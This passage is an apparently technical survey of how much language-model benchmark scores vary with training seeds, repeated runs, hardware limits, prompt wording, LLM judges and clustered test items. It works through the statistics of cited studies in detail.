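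*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with three seeds, and the runs averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of downstream tasks. The standard deviation is 0.25 points, but with only three runs its 95% interval is 0.13 to 1.6. The benefit of the training method under study varied less (1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points) because each comparison used the same seed for both versions of the model.

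*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated only the last tenth of one pretraining run, on three separate sets of data. The average scores over ten tests were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6. Scores on individual tests varied more, with one ranging from 63.1 to 64.8. As with Jordan's image sets, a steady average over many tests doesn't guarantee that each test has a small floor. Because the three runs shared the first 90% of training, they can't show how much an independent start would have changed the scores.

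Scores can vary much more after fine-tuning, which is the further training of an existing model on a narrower task. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) tested fine-tuning with five seeds on two collections of language tasks, GLUE and SuperGLUE. Scores on the least stable task had a standard deviation of 4.3 points (a variance of 18 squared points). Independent outcomes on a test of 100 items can have a standard deviation of up to 5 points, so this spread alone is not evidence of a floor.

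The clearest recent case has more items. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a Qwen model with 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and tested it on 1,000 items without random sampling of the answers:

| Seed | Mean score | Score on logic items | Answers without the requested final line |
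|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The standard deviation of the mean score is 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the sampling error for a benchmark of this size at ±3.4 points. If that is a 95% margin, the standard error is about 1.7 points, which is below the bottom of the interval, and the best estimate of the floor is about 4 points. With that floor, 1,000 items would be worth at most about 120 independent ones for a claim about the training recipe rather than one trained model.

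The individual results also suggest that the items moved together because a single change in a model's behavior can affect many items at once. The low-scoring model often left out the answer line that the grader required, so it could lose points on any kind of item. In another example from the paper, a change of seed cut the share of correct answers on logic items whose answer was "True" from 84.7% to 17.3%. The model had begun to answer "Unknown" where it used to answer "True", so the other two kinds of logic item were unaffected.

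The interval is based on only three runs and assumes that scores follow a bell curve, but two good results and one bad one look more like an occasional failure. The figure also comes from one configuration of one model. Even so, because of it, Kirouane and Petrocheilos no longer trust five conclusions they had drawn from single runs. They calculate that, at this level of variation, detecting a difference of 6.3 points would take about 11 seeds for each recipe, and detecting 3.2 points would take about 40. They still trust only one accuracy difference between recipes, 6.9 points, which comes from comparing 15 separately trained models.

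Other results varied little between the three models. All of them reasoned in Greek, and the median length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. The same set of trainings can therefore have a large floor for one measure and a small one for another.

Jordan's finding about unfamiliar test items has a parallel in language models. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) trained a speech-recognising language model with six seeds. Its word error rate varied by 0.04 points between seeds on recordings from LibriSpeech, the source of its training data, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection. The paper attributes most of the increase to the shift away from the training data and some of it to harder recordings. For language models, a floor measured on familiar material may poorly predict the floor on a new kind of task.

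### Ten runs of a coding agent

Repeating an evaluation takes much less compute than repeating the training. Bjarnason and colleagues ran six agents, each a model in a particular scaffold, at two temperatures on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They ran each of the twelve configurations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Depending on the configuration, the standard deviation of the mean score between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5, and the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

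Independent tasks could produce all of this variation. With 500 independent tasks, a standard deviation of 1.5 points requires only that p(1 − p) average 0.1125, less than half its maximum of 0.25. Determining whether results on different tasks were also correlated requires knowing how often runs of the same task disagreed.

The paper doesn't list results for each task, but for two agents it gives the average probability that at least one of five runs succeeds, and the average probability that all five do. The gap between these is the probability of a mixed result, some passes and some failures. For a task with success rate p, it is

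1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵ = 5x(1 − x), where x = p(1 − p)

Since x can't exceed 1/4, it must lie between 1/5 and 4/15 of the gap. The same limits apply to the averages over tasks, so the published figures are enough for an approximate test:

| | DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold | Devstral-2 in the nano-agent scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of five runs succeeds | 52.9% | 76.2% |
| All five runs succeed | 15.5% | 49.1% |
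| Average p(1 − p) | 0.075 to 0.100 | 0.054 to 0.072 |
| Standard deviation if tasks were independent | 1.2 to 1.4 points | 1.0 to 1.2 points |
| Observed standard deviation | 1.5 points | 1.1 points |

The observed standard deviations are close to what independent tasks would give. But ten runs can estimate a standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value, and the 95% intervals are 1.0 to 2.7 points for the first agent and 0.8 to 2.0 for the second. The results are consistent with no floor, but also with a floor of up to about 2.4 points for the first agent and 1.7 for the second.

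Pooling the twelve configurations would give a more precise test. Their average variance is 1.9 squared points, which independent tasks would produce if p(1 − p) averaged 0.094. That value is within the range for the first agent in the table and above the range for the second, so the result of the pooled test depends on the other ten configurations. The item-level results could settle the question.

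Detecting a small floor by adding runs alone can take hundreds of runs. Adding items makes the floor easier to detect, although it doesn't lower it. In the 500-item example, with an average p(1 − p) of 0.1, a floor of half a point would raise the standard deviation only from 1.41 to 1.50 points, and that difference would reach two standard errors only after about 550 runs. With 5,000 items, the same floor would raise the standard deviation from 0.45 to 0.67 points, and about 9 runs would be enough.

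Even a clear finding of no floor would apply only to what changed between the ten runs. Each configuration used the same trained model, scaffold and instructions in every run, so the spread between runs does not include the effect of changing the scaffold. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in one scaffold and 34.9% in the other, a gap far larger than any difference between repeated runs. Devstral-2 ran on its developer's servers, and *Identical Runs, Different Results* notes that the software, load and routing behind a hosted model can change at any time, so its runs may include some shared variation of that kind.

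### Repeated runs of small suites

On small suites, the scatter of individual items can easily be mistaken for a shared shift. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on three sets of mathematics problems and reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Two of the sets have only 30 and 40 problems. With independent outcomes on 30 problems, the mean score can have a standard deviation of up to 9.1 points, so the lower part of the reported range can be explained without a floor. Values above 9.1 would require one, but the paper also describes the 15 points more loosely as variation, so that figure may be a difference between runs rather than a standard deviation.

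*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) looked for shared shifts more directly. It tested one model with ten reasoning strategies, such as writing out intermediate steps or searching through several partial solutions, and twelve models with one simple prompt. The six tasks had 50 to 109 items each, and most combinations had 30 runs.

They then divided the variance of the item-level scores among several sources. One of these, the repeat effect, is the extent to which a combination's scores on all items were higher or lower together in a particular run. It accounted for 1.2% of the variance in the comparison of strategies and 0.6% in the comparison of models.

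These shares sound negligible, but a shared correlation of 0.01 would cap the effective number of items at 100. On the other hand, some repeat effect appears even when items are independent, because by luck some runs contain more passes than others. With N items, that luck accounts for about 1/N of the variance within items. *ReasonBENCH* gives no significance test for the repeat effects, but it reports enough to estimate what luck would produce:

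| | Strategies | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Variance within items (repeat effect, token use and unexplained) | 31.7% | 28.1% |
| Repeat effect expected from independent items | about 0.4% | about 0.3% |
| Most that independent items could produce on average | about 0.6% | about 0.6% |
| Reported repeat effect | 1.2% | 0.6% |

The expected values assume that the variance within items is similar across the six tasks. The row below them assumes the extreme case, in which all of this variance comes from the two tasks with 50 items. Both rows also assume that Potatmitis and colleagues assigned variance to each source in turn, as their description of a fixed order suggests. If their method had already subtracted the effect of luck, the whole reported share would be an excess.

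For strategies, the repeat effect is about three times the expected value and twice the maximum that independent items could produce. Luck is unlikely to explain this across dozens of combinations with about 30 runs each, so it is fairly good evidence that items moved together. For models, the reported 0.6% is about equal to that maximum, so the evidence is weak.

If the expected value is right, the excess for strategies is about 0.8% of the variance. The strategies average about 29%, and pass-or-fail scores with that mean have a variance of about 0.2, so the excess corresponds to a typical floor of about 4 points. This figure is an average over very different strategies and tasks, and a few erratic combinations could account for most of it.

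The cause of the differences between runs is also unknown. Potatmitis and colleagues suggest batching and other changes in the providers' systems as possible causes, but they did not test these. A run in which many requests failed would have the same effect on the scores.

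## Experiments that change the hardware, the prompt or the judge

Several researchers tested how much a score depends on the prompt, the hardware or the judge by changing one of these and keeping the test items the same.

The floor from such a shift depends on how often evaluators use each setting. A gap of 6 points between two settings gives a floor of 3 points if evaluators are equally likely to use either, and no floor if they all use the same one.

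### Memory limits for a coding agent

In Terminal-Bench, an AI agent completes tasks by typing commands on a computer, so the computer is part of the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) describes an experiment on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. The company kept the same Claude model, harness (another name for the scaffold) and tasks, and changed only the computing resources, using six settings that ranged from a strict limit to no limit.

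Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of a machine's processor and memory. The software that manages containers has a setting for the amount it guarantees and another for the limit above which it kills the container. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommended a single amount for each task. Anthropic's system used that amount as both the guarantee and the limit, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt. The service behind the official leaderboard let containers temporarily exceed the recommended amount. Anthropic discovered the difference because its scores did not match the leaderboard's.

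| Change in the limit | Tasks lost to infrastructure errors | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| From the recommended amount to 3 times as much | fell from 5.8% to 2.1% | no clear change (p = 0.40) |
| From 3 times as much to no limit | fell from 2.1% to 0.5% | rose by almost 4 points |
| Whole range | fell from 5.8% to 0.5% | rose by 6 points (p < 0.01) |

Up to three times the recommended amount, the extra memory mostly prevented errors in attempts that would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the score rose faster than the errors fell, because the agent could use methods that need a lot of memory. For example, one task is to fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing the standard Python data science packages, which exhausts the memory under a tight limit before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need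 very little memory.

More memory helped with only some of the tasks, but adding more tasks still wouldn't average out its effect. If a tenth of the tasks gain 60 points each and the rest gain nothing, the mean rises by 6 points, and it would rise just as much in a suite ten times as long with the same mix of tasks.

The 6-point gap is between the extremes, so it overstates the floor. Scores within a 6-point range can't have a standard deviation above 3 points. Over the moderate settings, the spread was just under 2 points, which limits the standard deviation to 1 point. With only 89 tasks, item-sampling variance alone can give a standard error of about 5 points for new tasks, so a 1-point floor would hardly matter. It would matter for a claim about only those 89 tasks, or for a much longer suite.

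The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose software issues need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 of these issues ten times each, and providing five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points. The company has also noticed scores changing with the time of day, perhaps because its model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it has not measured this. It recommends being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their settings.

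### Choosing a setting where the score is flat

Anthropic recommends specifying the guaranteed amount of resources and the limit separately, and setting them so that scores at the guaranteed amount and at the limit differ by no more than noise. Terminal-Bench adopted this method for version 4.0, and Gian Segato, who wrote the Anthropic post, ran the calibration. The maintainers ran the tasks with a large surplus of resources, then chose limits that did not affect the final scores. They also gave every task a time limit of eight hours, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. Terminal-Bench (2026) had already found that eight tasks in version 2.0 had too few resources for at least one valid solution to finish reliably.

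Calibration reduces the variance from conditions differently than averaging over many settings does. If the score is the same anywhere between two limits, it doesn't matter which one a laboratory uses.

A result of p = 0.40 shows only that the experiment did not detect a difference, and with 89 tasks it could easily miss a real difference of a point or two. A limit that is high enough for current models may also be too low for later ones that behave differently. Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5, and it sometimes ran out of time even with eight hours per task.

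### Four sensible wordings and a broken one

A prompt's wording has a main effect on the average score, which adding items doesn't reduce. It also has effects that vary from item to item, which average out over many items. Messing measured both on 200 MMLU questions. Three models answered every question under four wordings and three temperatures, eight times for each combination. The task and answer format were the same in all four wordings.

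The mean score ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four wordings, and the prompt terms together accounted for 2.7% of the mean score's variance. Differences between questions accounted for about 80%.

Four values with that range must have a standard deviation between 0.57 and 0.81 points, whatever the two middle values are. At an accuracy of about 84%, a floor of that size would exceed the error from ordinary scatter in outcomes once the test had somewhere between 2,000 and 4,100 items. The estimate is rough because four wordings are too few to estimate a standard deviation well, and because averaging over three models hides cases where a wording suits one model but not another.

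Messing had also tried a fifth wording, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter. Many responses to it hit the length limit, so Messing excluded it. Including it and marking the truncated responses wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance to 70%. MMLU's floor from its prompt is therefore either negligible or very large, depending on whether a reasonable evaluator might have used the fifth wording. Most evaluators would have noticed the truncated answers and fixed the prompt, so excluding that wording seems right.

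### Typos, quotation marks and paraphrases

*Brittlebench* made rougher changes. It altered every question in six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, in one way at a time, for example by adding typos, putting five quotation marks at each end of the prompt, or having a language model paraphrase the question. Eight models answered each version once. Another language model checked 2,400 questions with the riskiest kinds of alteration and found only five that had lost information needed for the answer.

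The table shows how much four of the alterations changed the average accuracy over the six benchmarks, in percentage points, for six of the models.

| Model | Original accuracy | Typos | Quotation marks | Line breaks | Free paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | −4.3 | −1.9 | +1.0 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | −9.3 | −0.8 | −0.1 | −4.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | −7.5 | −4.6 | −2.0 | −0.2 |
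| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | −8.5 | −16.5 | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | −7.5 | −6.7 | +0.3 | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | −9.3 | −21.6 | −3.3 | +3.2 |

These are main effects, although each includes some chance variation because the models answered only once. Typos lowered every model's score, so a score on clean text is biased upwards as a measure of how well a model handles carelessly typed questions. This bias isn't a variance floor, because benchmark builders don't choose at random between clean text and text full of typos.

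The choice of padding character or paraphrase is closer to random. Qwen3 8B's scores on the original text, three kinds of padding (quotation marks, spaces and line breaks) and three kinds of paraphrase have a standard deviation of 6.1 points. Leaving out the quotation marks reduces it to 0.6 points, so one questionable prompt accounts for almost the whole floor, as with Messing's fifth wording.

In its better-known result, *Brittlebench* attributes about half of the variance in right and wrong answers to the altered text for most of the open models. Only a tiny part of that half can create a floor. Suppose a new wording turns 10% of items from passes into failures and another 10% from failures into passes. A fifth of the results change, but the expected mean stays the same. Such flips would typically move the mean by 2 points on 500 items and by 0.2 on 50,000. If the new wording instead turned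 10% of items from passes into failures and only 6% from failures into passes, the mean would fall by 4 points on a suite of any length.

The published averages are enough to roughly separate the sources of variance for Llama 3.3 70B. Its mean score has a standard deviation of 2.7 points across the original text and 15 altered versions. The corresponding variance is about 0.3% of the variance of a single pass-or-fail outcome at the model's average score of 64%. Nearly all of the half must therefore come from items that changed in different directions, shifts on one benchmark that cancelled shifts on another, and chance in the answers.

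The headline figure greatly exaggerates the share of the variance that more items can't reduce, but even 0.3% is enough to limit a long suite. If an evaluator picked one of those 16 versions at random, the effective number of items could not exceed about 320. The limit would be higher for realistic prompts, without typos or missing words.

A single alteration also changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Some of these changes are due to chance, which can easily swap two models with nearly equal scores, but *Brittlebench* gives no comparison with repeated runs of the unaltered text.

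### Why a judge's preferences do not average out

When a language model grades the answers, the choice of judge can add much more uncertainty to the mean score than the prompt wording does. Messing had three judges rate 141 responses from the safety benchmark AILuminate. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the mean score, and differences in how the prompt wording affected each judge's ratings accounted for another 12.4%. The wording itself accounted for less than 0.5%. Adding items reduces neither of the judge components, so even unlimited items would lower the standard error by at most a quarter. Messing estimates that using three judges with three wordings each would lower it by 49%, at nine times the cost.

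Asking the same judge again does little to reduce judging error. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), judges voted several times on which of two responses was better. The correlation between errors in one judge's votes on the same item was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges. Five votes were therefore equivalent to about 1.0 independent votes for the Qwen3 judges and 1.3 for the MiniMax judges. For the smallest Qwen3 judge, using the majority of five votes instead of a single vote raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

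As with prompts, a judge's overall strictness cancels in a comparison of two systems on the same items, but a preference for one system does not. Anand builds on this difference, treating a score as a sum of parts:

score = overall mean + system + item + judge + system-by-item + system-by-judge + item-by-judge + system-by-item-by-judge + run

A system is a language model with a particular prompt configuration. Suppose one judge grades systems A and B on the same N items, and we subtract B's average score from A's. The overall mean, item, judge and item-by-judge parts of the score are identical for both systems, so they cancel. The system-by-item part has a separate value for each item, so averaging a system's scores over the N items divides that part's variance by N.

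The system-by-judge part is how much this judge favours or penalises a system beyond what other judges would. It might come from a liking for long answers or for a certain style. For a given system and judge it is one number, and that number is in all N scores. The average of N copies of a number is the number itself, so N never enters the term. With J judges, the average contains J different numbers, so the term is divided by J. With R ratings of each answer by each judge, the error variance of a system's score in such a comparison is

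σ²(system by item)/N + σ²(system by judge)/J + σ²(system by item by judge)/(NJ) + σ²(run)/(NJR)

This is the same pattern as in the earlier formula for conditions, items and runs, where only the condition term had no N. As the number of items grows without limit under one judge, σ²(system by judge) is all that remains. The reliability of differences between systems then approaches

σ²(system) / [σ²(system) + σ²(system by judge)]

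### Nine judges and six judges

Anand collected about 350,000 judgments to measure these terms. Nine judges each rated every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The answers came from 42 systems, made from 14 models with three prompt configurations each. The items came from three public benchmarks of open-ended questions (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and from a set of items that Anand had selected because systems scored very differently on them.

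Three of the nine judges were included to test extremes: a deliberately weak model, an old one, and a second copy of another judge reached through a different provider. Anand regards the six current models as the main panel. The table gives the reliability that a single judge approaches with unlimited items. The last two columns show how many judges it would take to reach a reliability of 0.8, a conventional threshold, with 30 items and three ratings per answer.

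| Item set | Limit, nine judges | Limit, six current judges | Judges needed, from nine | Judges needed, from six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Anand's selected items | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |

None of the four sets can reach a reliability of 0.8 with a single judge drawn from all nine, however many items it has, but three of them can if the pool is limited to the six current judges. A reliability figure for a judged benchmark therefore means little without a description of the pool of judges.

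Like any reliability figure, these limits also depend on which systems are in the study, but the smallest detectable difference between two systems does not. With one judge and unlimited items, that difference is 1.96 × √2 times the standard deviation of the system-by-judge part. For the nine-judge panel, it is between 0.40 and 1.09 points on the 0-to-5 scale, depending on the item set. On MT-Bench, the detectable difference is 0.63 points with 30 items and 0.54 with the benchmark's usual 80. Based on Anand's variances, unlimited items would lower it only to about 0.47.

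Published improvements are often smaller than that. Anand found 17 papers that claimed a gain on MT-Bench. The median gain was 0.17 points after conversion to the same scale, and all 17 were below the detectable difference. Some may well be real, but scores from a single judge drawn from that panel could not show that the gains would also appear with another judge.

Adding judges reduces the floor as the formula predicts. When Anand averaged groups of two or three judges, the remaining system-by-judge variance was typically within 1% of the predicted value. This only helps if the judges differ from one another. In a separate panel of five open models, judges from different model families disagreed about twice as much as judges from the same family, and serving one model through two providers produced hardly any disagreement.

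Anand also had systems answer the same questions twice, to create pairs with no true difference, and found significant differences in only 2.5% of comparisons. This test can't show how a judge's preference for one system affects comparisons between different systems, because both sets of answers in a pair come from the same system and any preference for it raises both scores equally.

The study has one author, and its data are available only on request. The six current judges come from only two companies, and only 17 items come from Arena-Hard. The term without N follows from the algebra regardless of the data, but the sizes in the table need confirmation.

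The grading instructions also affect the single-judge limit. All the figures above come from one general scoring guide. When Anand graded MT-Bench with the benchmark's own template, which uses a 1-to-10 scale and gives reference answers for some questions, the limit rose from 0.623 to 0.798 on matched systems, items and judges. The number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3.

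### Asking which answer is better

The limit on reliability nearly disappeared when the judges chose between two answers instead of scoring one. In this smaller experiment, four judges compared each system's answers with those of a fixed baseline model on 24 items, seeing each pair in both orders. After Anand removed incomplete results, 11 systems remained, and the reliability limit for a single judge was 0.986 (95% interval 0.934 to 1.000), where 1 would mean no limit.

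That doesn't mean one judge can resolve small differences. The systems' win rates ran from 10% to 87%, so almost any judge could rank most of them. The variances that give the limit of 0.986 also imply that, even with unlimited items, one judge can separate two systems only if their win rates differ by at least about 9 points. Anand calculates 10.1 points for 500 items and 9.8 for 805. The median gain in 53 published win-rate comparisons was 7.0 points, and 70% of the gains were too small to detect with one judge.

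Anand argues that a 7-point effect is hard to detect with a few hundred pass-or-fail results. But at 805 items, nearly nine tenths of the error variance comes from the judge term, so adding items would hardly help. Adding a second judge lowers the detectable difference to about 7 points. The judge term is very uncertain because it is estimated from only 11 systems and four judges. With unlimited items, the detectable difference ranges from 5 to 13 points across estimates from single presentation orders, with and without the oldest models.

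Pairwise grading also adds a condition, the order of the answers. A system's win rate was 8.6 points higher when its answer came first than when the same answer came second. Yang and colleagues found a similar bias in a strong judge, MiniMax-M2.7, which changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they swapped the answers.

If every system's answer comes first, the average advantage of being first cancels in comparisons between systems, but differences in that advantage between systems do not. These differences had a standard deviation of 7.3 points. Some of that variation is presumably chance, but more items in the same order would not reduce the rest. Running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results removes it, but doubles the number of judgments.

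### When a fixed setting adds no variance

A benchmark's maintainers can reply that none of this variation is error. If the rules fix the memory limit, the prompt and the judge, those settings are part of what the score measures, and a score from another judge would measure something else. In statistical terms, a condition adds variance only if it is random, meaning that a repetition might use another one from the same population. A condition is fixed if every repetition would use it again.

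This reply is correct for many uses of a score. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) describes a submission from OpenBlock Labs that appeared to take first place. The company had allowed 30 minutes for every task, although the official limit for most was five. The maintainers removed the score because a longer limit makes a task easier. The company then reran its agent with the official limits and regained first place. The leaderboard was meant to measure performance under those limits only, so nobody needed to estimate the variance across different time limits.

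Under Terminal-Bench 4.0's versioning rules, a change to the tasks or to the agent's tools or resources requires a new main version number, and everyone has to run their agents again. Anthropic similarly says that agents with different resources and time limits "aren't taking the same test".

Treating a fixed condition as random is also a mistake, because it makes the error bar too wide. Messing's 95% intervals allow for new prompts and judges. When the target was the average over a fixed panel, they contained it 99% to 100% of the time.

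However, the reply works only if the setting is the same each time. Anthropic and the Terminal-Bench leaderboard used the same recommended amounts of memory and got different scores, because the recommendations did not specify when to kill a container. A judge that runs on its developer's servers may change without notice, so a name such as "GPT-5 as judge" may not identify a single, unchanging judge. Kishore therefore recommends recording the exact version and the date of use.

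### When the claim goes beyond the setting

Whether a condition is fixed depends on what someone claims about the score, as in these examples:

| Claim | Does the choice of condition add variance? |
|---|---|
| This agent solves 60% of Terminal-Bench 4.0 under the official limits | No, the limits are part of the claim |
| Our chatbot handles 90% of such requests with the prompt we use | No, the company will keep that prompt |
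| This judge rates model A's answers above model B's | No, the claim is only about this judge |
| Model A writes better answers than model B | Yes, another competent judge might disagree |
| Model A is better at terminal work than model B | Yes, another reasonable harness or memory limit might reverse the order |

Most announcements of new models make claims like the last two, even when the results behind them support only the first three.

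Testing all the models under one setting makes the comparison fair for that setting, but doesn't show that the result holds under others. For example, a tight memory limit favours a model that writes lean code, while a generous one favours a model that installs large packages. Both limits are reasonable, but neither establishes a ranking for terminal work in general.

Messing estimated the size of this problem from 22,198 attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 17 models under six harnesses. Each harness helped some models more than others, and these differences from its average effect had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If the differences are independent, the gap between two models measured in one harness is off by about 5 points from this source alone. The leaderboard's intervals, which cover only the variation between repeated runs of the same 89 tasks, did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs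 of neighbouring models. After Messing added the variation between tasks and between harnesses, all 16 pairs overlapped.

The leaderboard's four separations may all be right for its standard harness, but they are not evidence that the same models would lead in another one. Developers don't always use the same harness when they announce results. *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a summary of published results, lists 82% for Claude Mythos Preview in the standard harness and 75.1% for GPT-5.4 in a specialised one, and notes that the comparison is inexact.

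Kishore's simulated ratings show that consistency under one setting can easily be mistaken for reliability across settings. Five repeated ratings with the same prompt and judge agreed almost perfectly, with a typical coefficient of 0.93. For a claim that should hold for other prompts and judges, the reliability of a single rating was only 0.74. The first figure suits the few people who only want to know how that judge rates.

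Evaluators deliberately choose some conditions, such as the memory limit and the temperature, so it is hard to say what population a random draw would come from. A standard deviation over six deliberately spaced memory limits, for example, depends on the spacing. Messing therefore treats temperature as fixed, and suggests reporting the scores at different temperatures side by side instead of including their variation in an error bar. The same approach works for memory, since readers learn more from seeing that the score is 6 points higher with no memory limit than from seeing a somewhat wider interval.

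Averaging over conditions also can't remove an error that all of them share. If every judge favours long answers, that preference counts as a real difference between systems and raises the measured reliability. In Anand's public item sets, length explained 13% to 17% of the variance between systems, though longer answers may sometimes deserve their higher scores. On a set of article summaries that human experts had also graded, increasing from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but raised the rank correlation with the experts only from 0.60 to 0.71.

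## Evidence from grouped items and replacement test sets

Many test suites grow by adding items related to existing ones. A reading test has several questions about each passage, and a coding suite takes many tasks from one project's code repository. These items lower the variance of the mean score less than independently drawn items would. If every item in a suite shares a flaw, adding more items of the same kind doesn't reduce the resulting error.

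### Ten questions on each passage

Suppose a suite has 50 passages with ten questions each, and outcomes on two questions about the same passage have a correlation of 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 500 items estimate the mean about as precisely as 179 independent items would. Adding questions about the same passages can't raise the effective number of items above 50/0.2 = 250, but adding passages can.

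| Suite | Items | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 50 passages, 10 questions each | 500 | 179 |
| 50 passages, 20 questions each | 1,000 | 208 |
| 50 passages, unlimited questions | unlimited | 250 |
| 100 passages, 10 questions each | 1,000 | 357 |
| 500 passages, 1 question each | 500 | 500 |

At a mean score of 70%, the ordinary formula gives the original suite a standard error of 2.0 points. The correct figure is 3.4, and adding unlimited questions on the same passages would lower it only to 2.9.

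An evaluator can correct for this without knowing the correlation. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences. A cluster is a group of related items, such as the questions about one passage. For n items with a mean score of s̄,

clustered variance of the mean = ordinary variance of the mean + (1/n²) × sum of (s − s̄)(s′ − s̄)

Here s and s′ are the scores on two different items in the same cluster, and the sum covers every such pair in both orders. If a model tends to do well on some passages and badly on others, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If outcomes within a passage are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

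Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, reports that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as ordinary ones. Miller gives figures for Anthropic's models on two reading tests, DROP and RACE-H, and on MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in several languages. The last column is calculated from the ratio of the two standard errors.

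| Suite | Items | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 points | 1.34 points | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,800 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives a much less precise score.

The choice of cluster depends on what would be sampled again for a new test suite, which Anthropic calls the unit of randomisation. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro as clusters when analysing the differences between neighbouring models. The median correlation within a subject was only 0.001, but with about 859 items per subject, that nearly doubles the variance. For one pair of models, whose gap came mostly from particular subjects, the variance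 was 31.5 times as large, so about 12,000 items were only as informative as 380 independent ones. But a new edition of MMLU-Pro would presumably cover the same 14 subjects, and for a claim about those subjects this correction is much too large.

### Templates, rules and repositories

Clustering can be extreme when a suite's builders generate many items from one source. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), which tests whether models can recommend maintenance for industrial equipment, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The correlation between questions on the same rule averages 0.90 across 30 models, so roughly 5,200 questions give only as much precision as about 130 independent ones. Accounting for this correlation widens the margin of error from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points. More questions on the same rules would add almost no precision, because even an unlimited number would be equivalent to about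 130 independent questions.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect directly by drawing many small suites from a large pool. The pool came from GSM-Symbolic, which turns school mathematics problems into templates and fills in new names and numbers. A small mathematics model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation across draws of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. Part of the difference arises because the 100-template suites used a large share of the available templates, which made them more alike. Most of it comes from the correlation within templates, which was about 0.74. At that correlation, going from five to ten problems per template lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%.

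Tasks from the same code repository are much less alike. Qiu analysed 129 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 repositories, and found a median correlation of 0.034 within a repository. If the tasks were spread evenly across the repositories, they would support a claim about repositories of this kind as well as about 210 independent tasks would. Unlimited tasks from the same 12 repositories would be equivalent to about 350. The real suite is equivalent to fewer than 210 because its tasks are spread unevenly, with only three repositories having 40 or more.

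Corrections based on the suite's own clusters work badly when the suite has few clusters. Qiu resampled whole clusters, which serves the same purpose as Miller's formula. With ten templates, the 95% intervals contained the target 85% of the time, compared with 51% for ordinary intervals. Coverage fell to 53% with tasks from two repositories and to zero with tasks from one. Qiu brought coverage close to 95% by taking the correlation from other data, such as earlier submissions.

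### Defects in a third of Terminal-Bench

The items in a suite also share the team that wrote and checked them. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 in *Benchmarks as Software* and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. The suite had passed human review, AI-assisted review and tests for exploits before its release. For the audit, AI agents examined each task's files, logs of earlier attempts and users' complaints, and reran the reference solutions. Human maintainers decided what to change.

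In 16 tasks, the instructions did not match the tests. Twelve tasks had changed since release because they relied on outside software or websites, and eight had an unsuitable environment or too few resources. Some tasks had more than one kind of defect.

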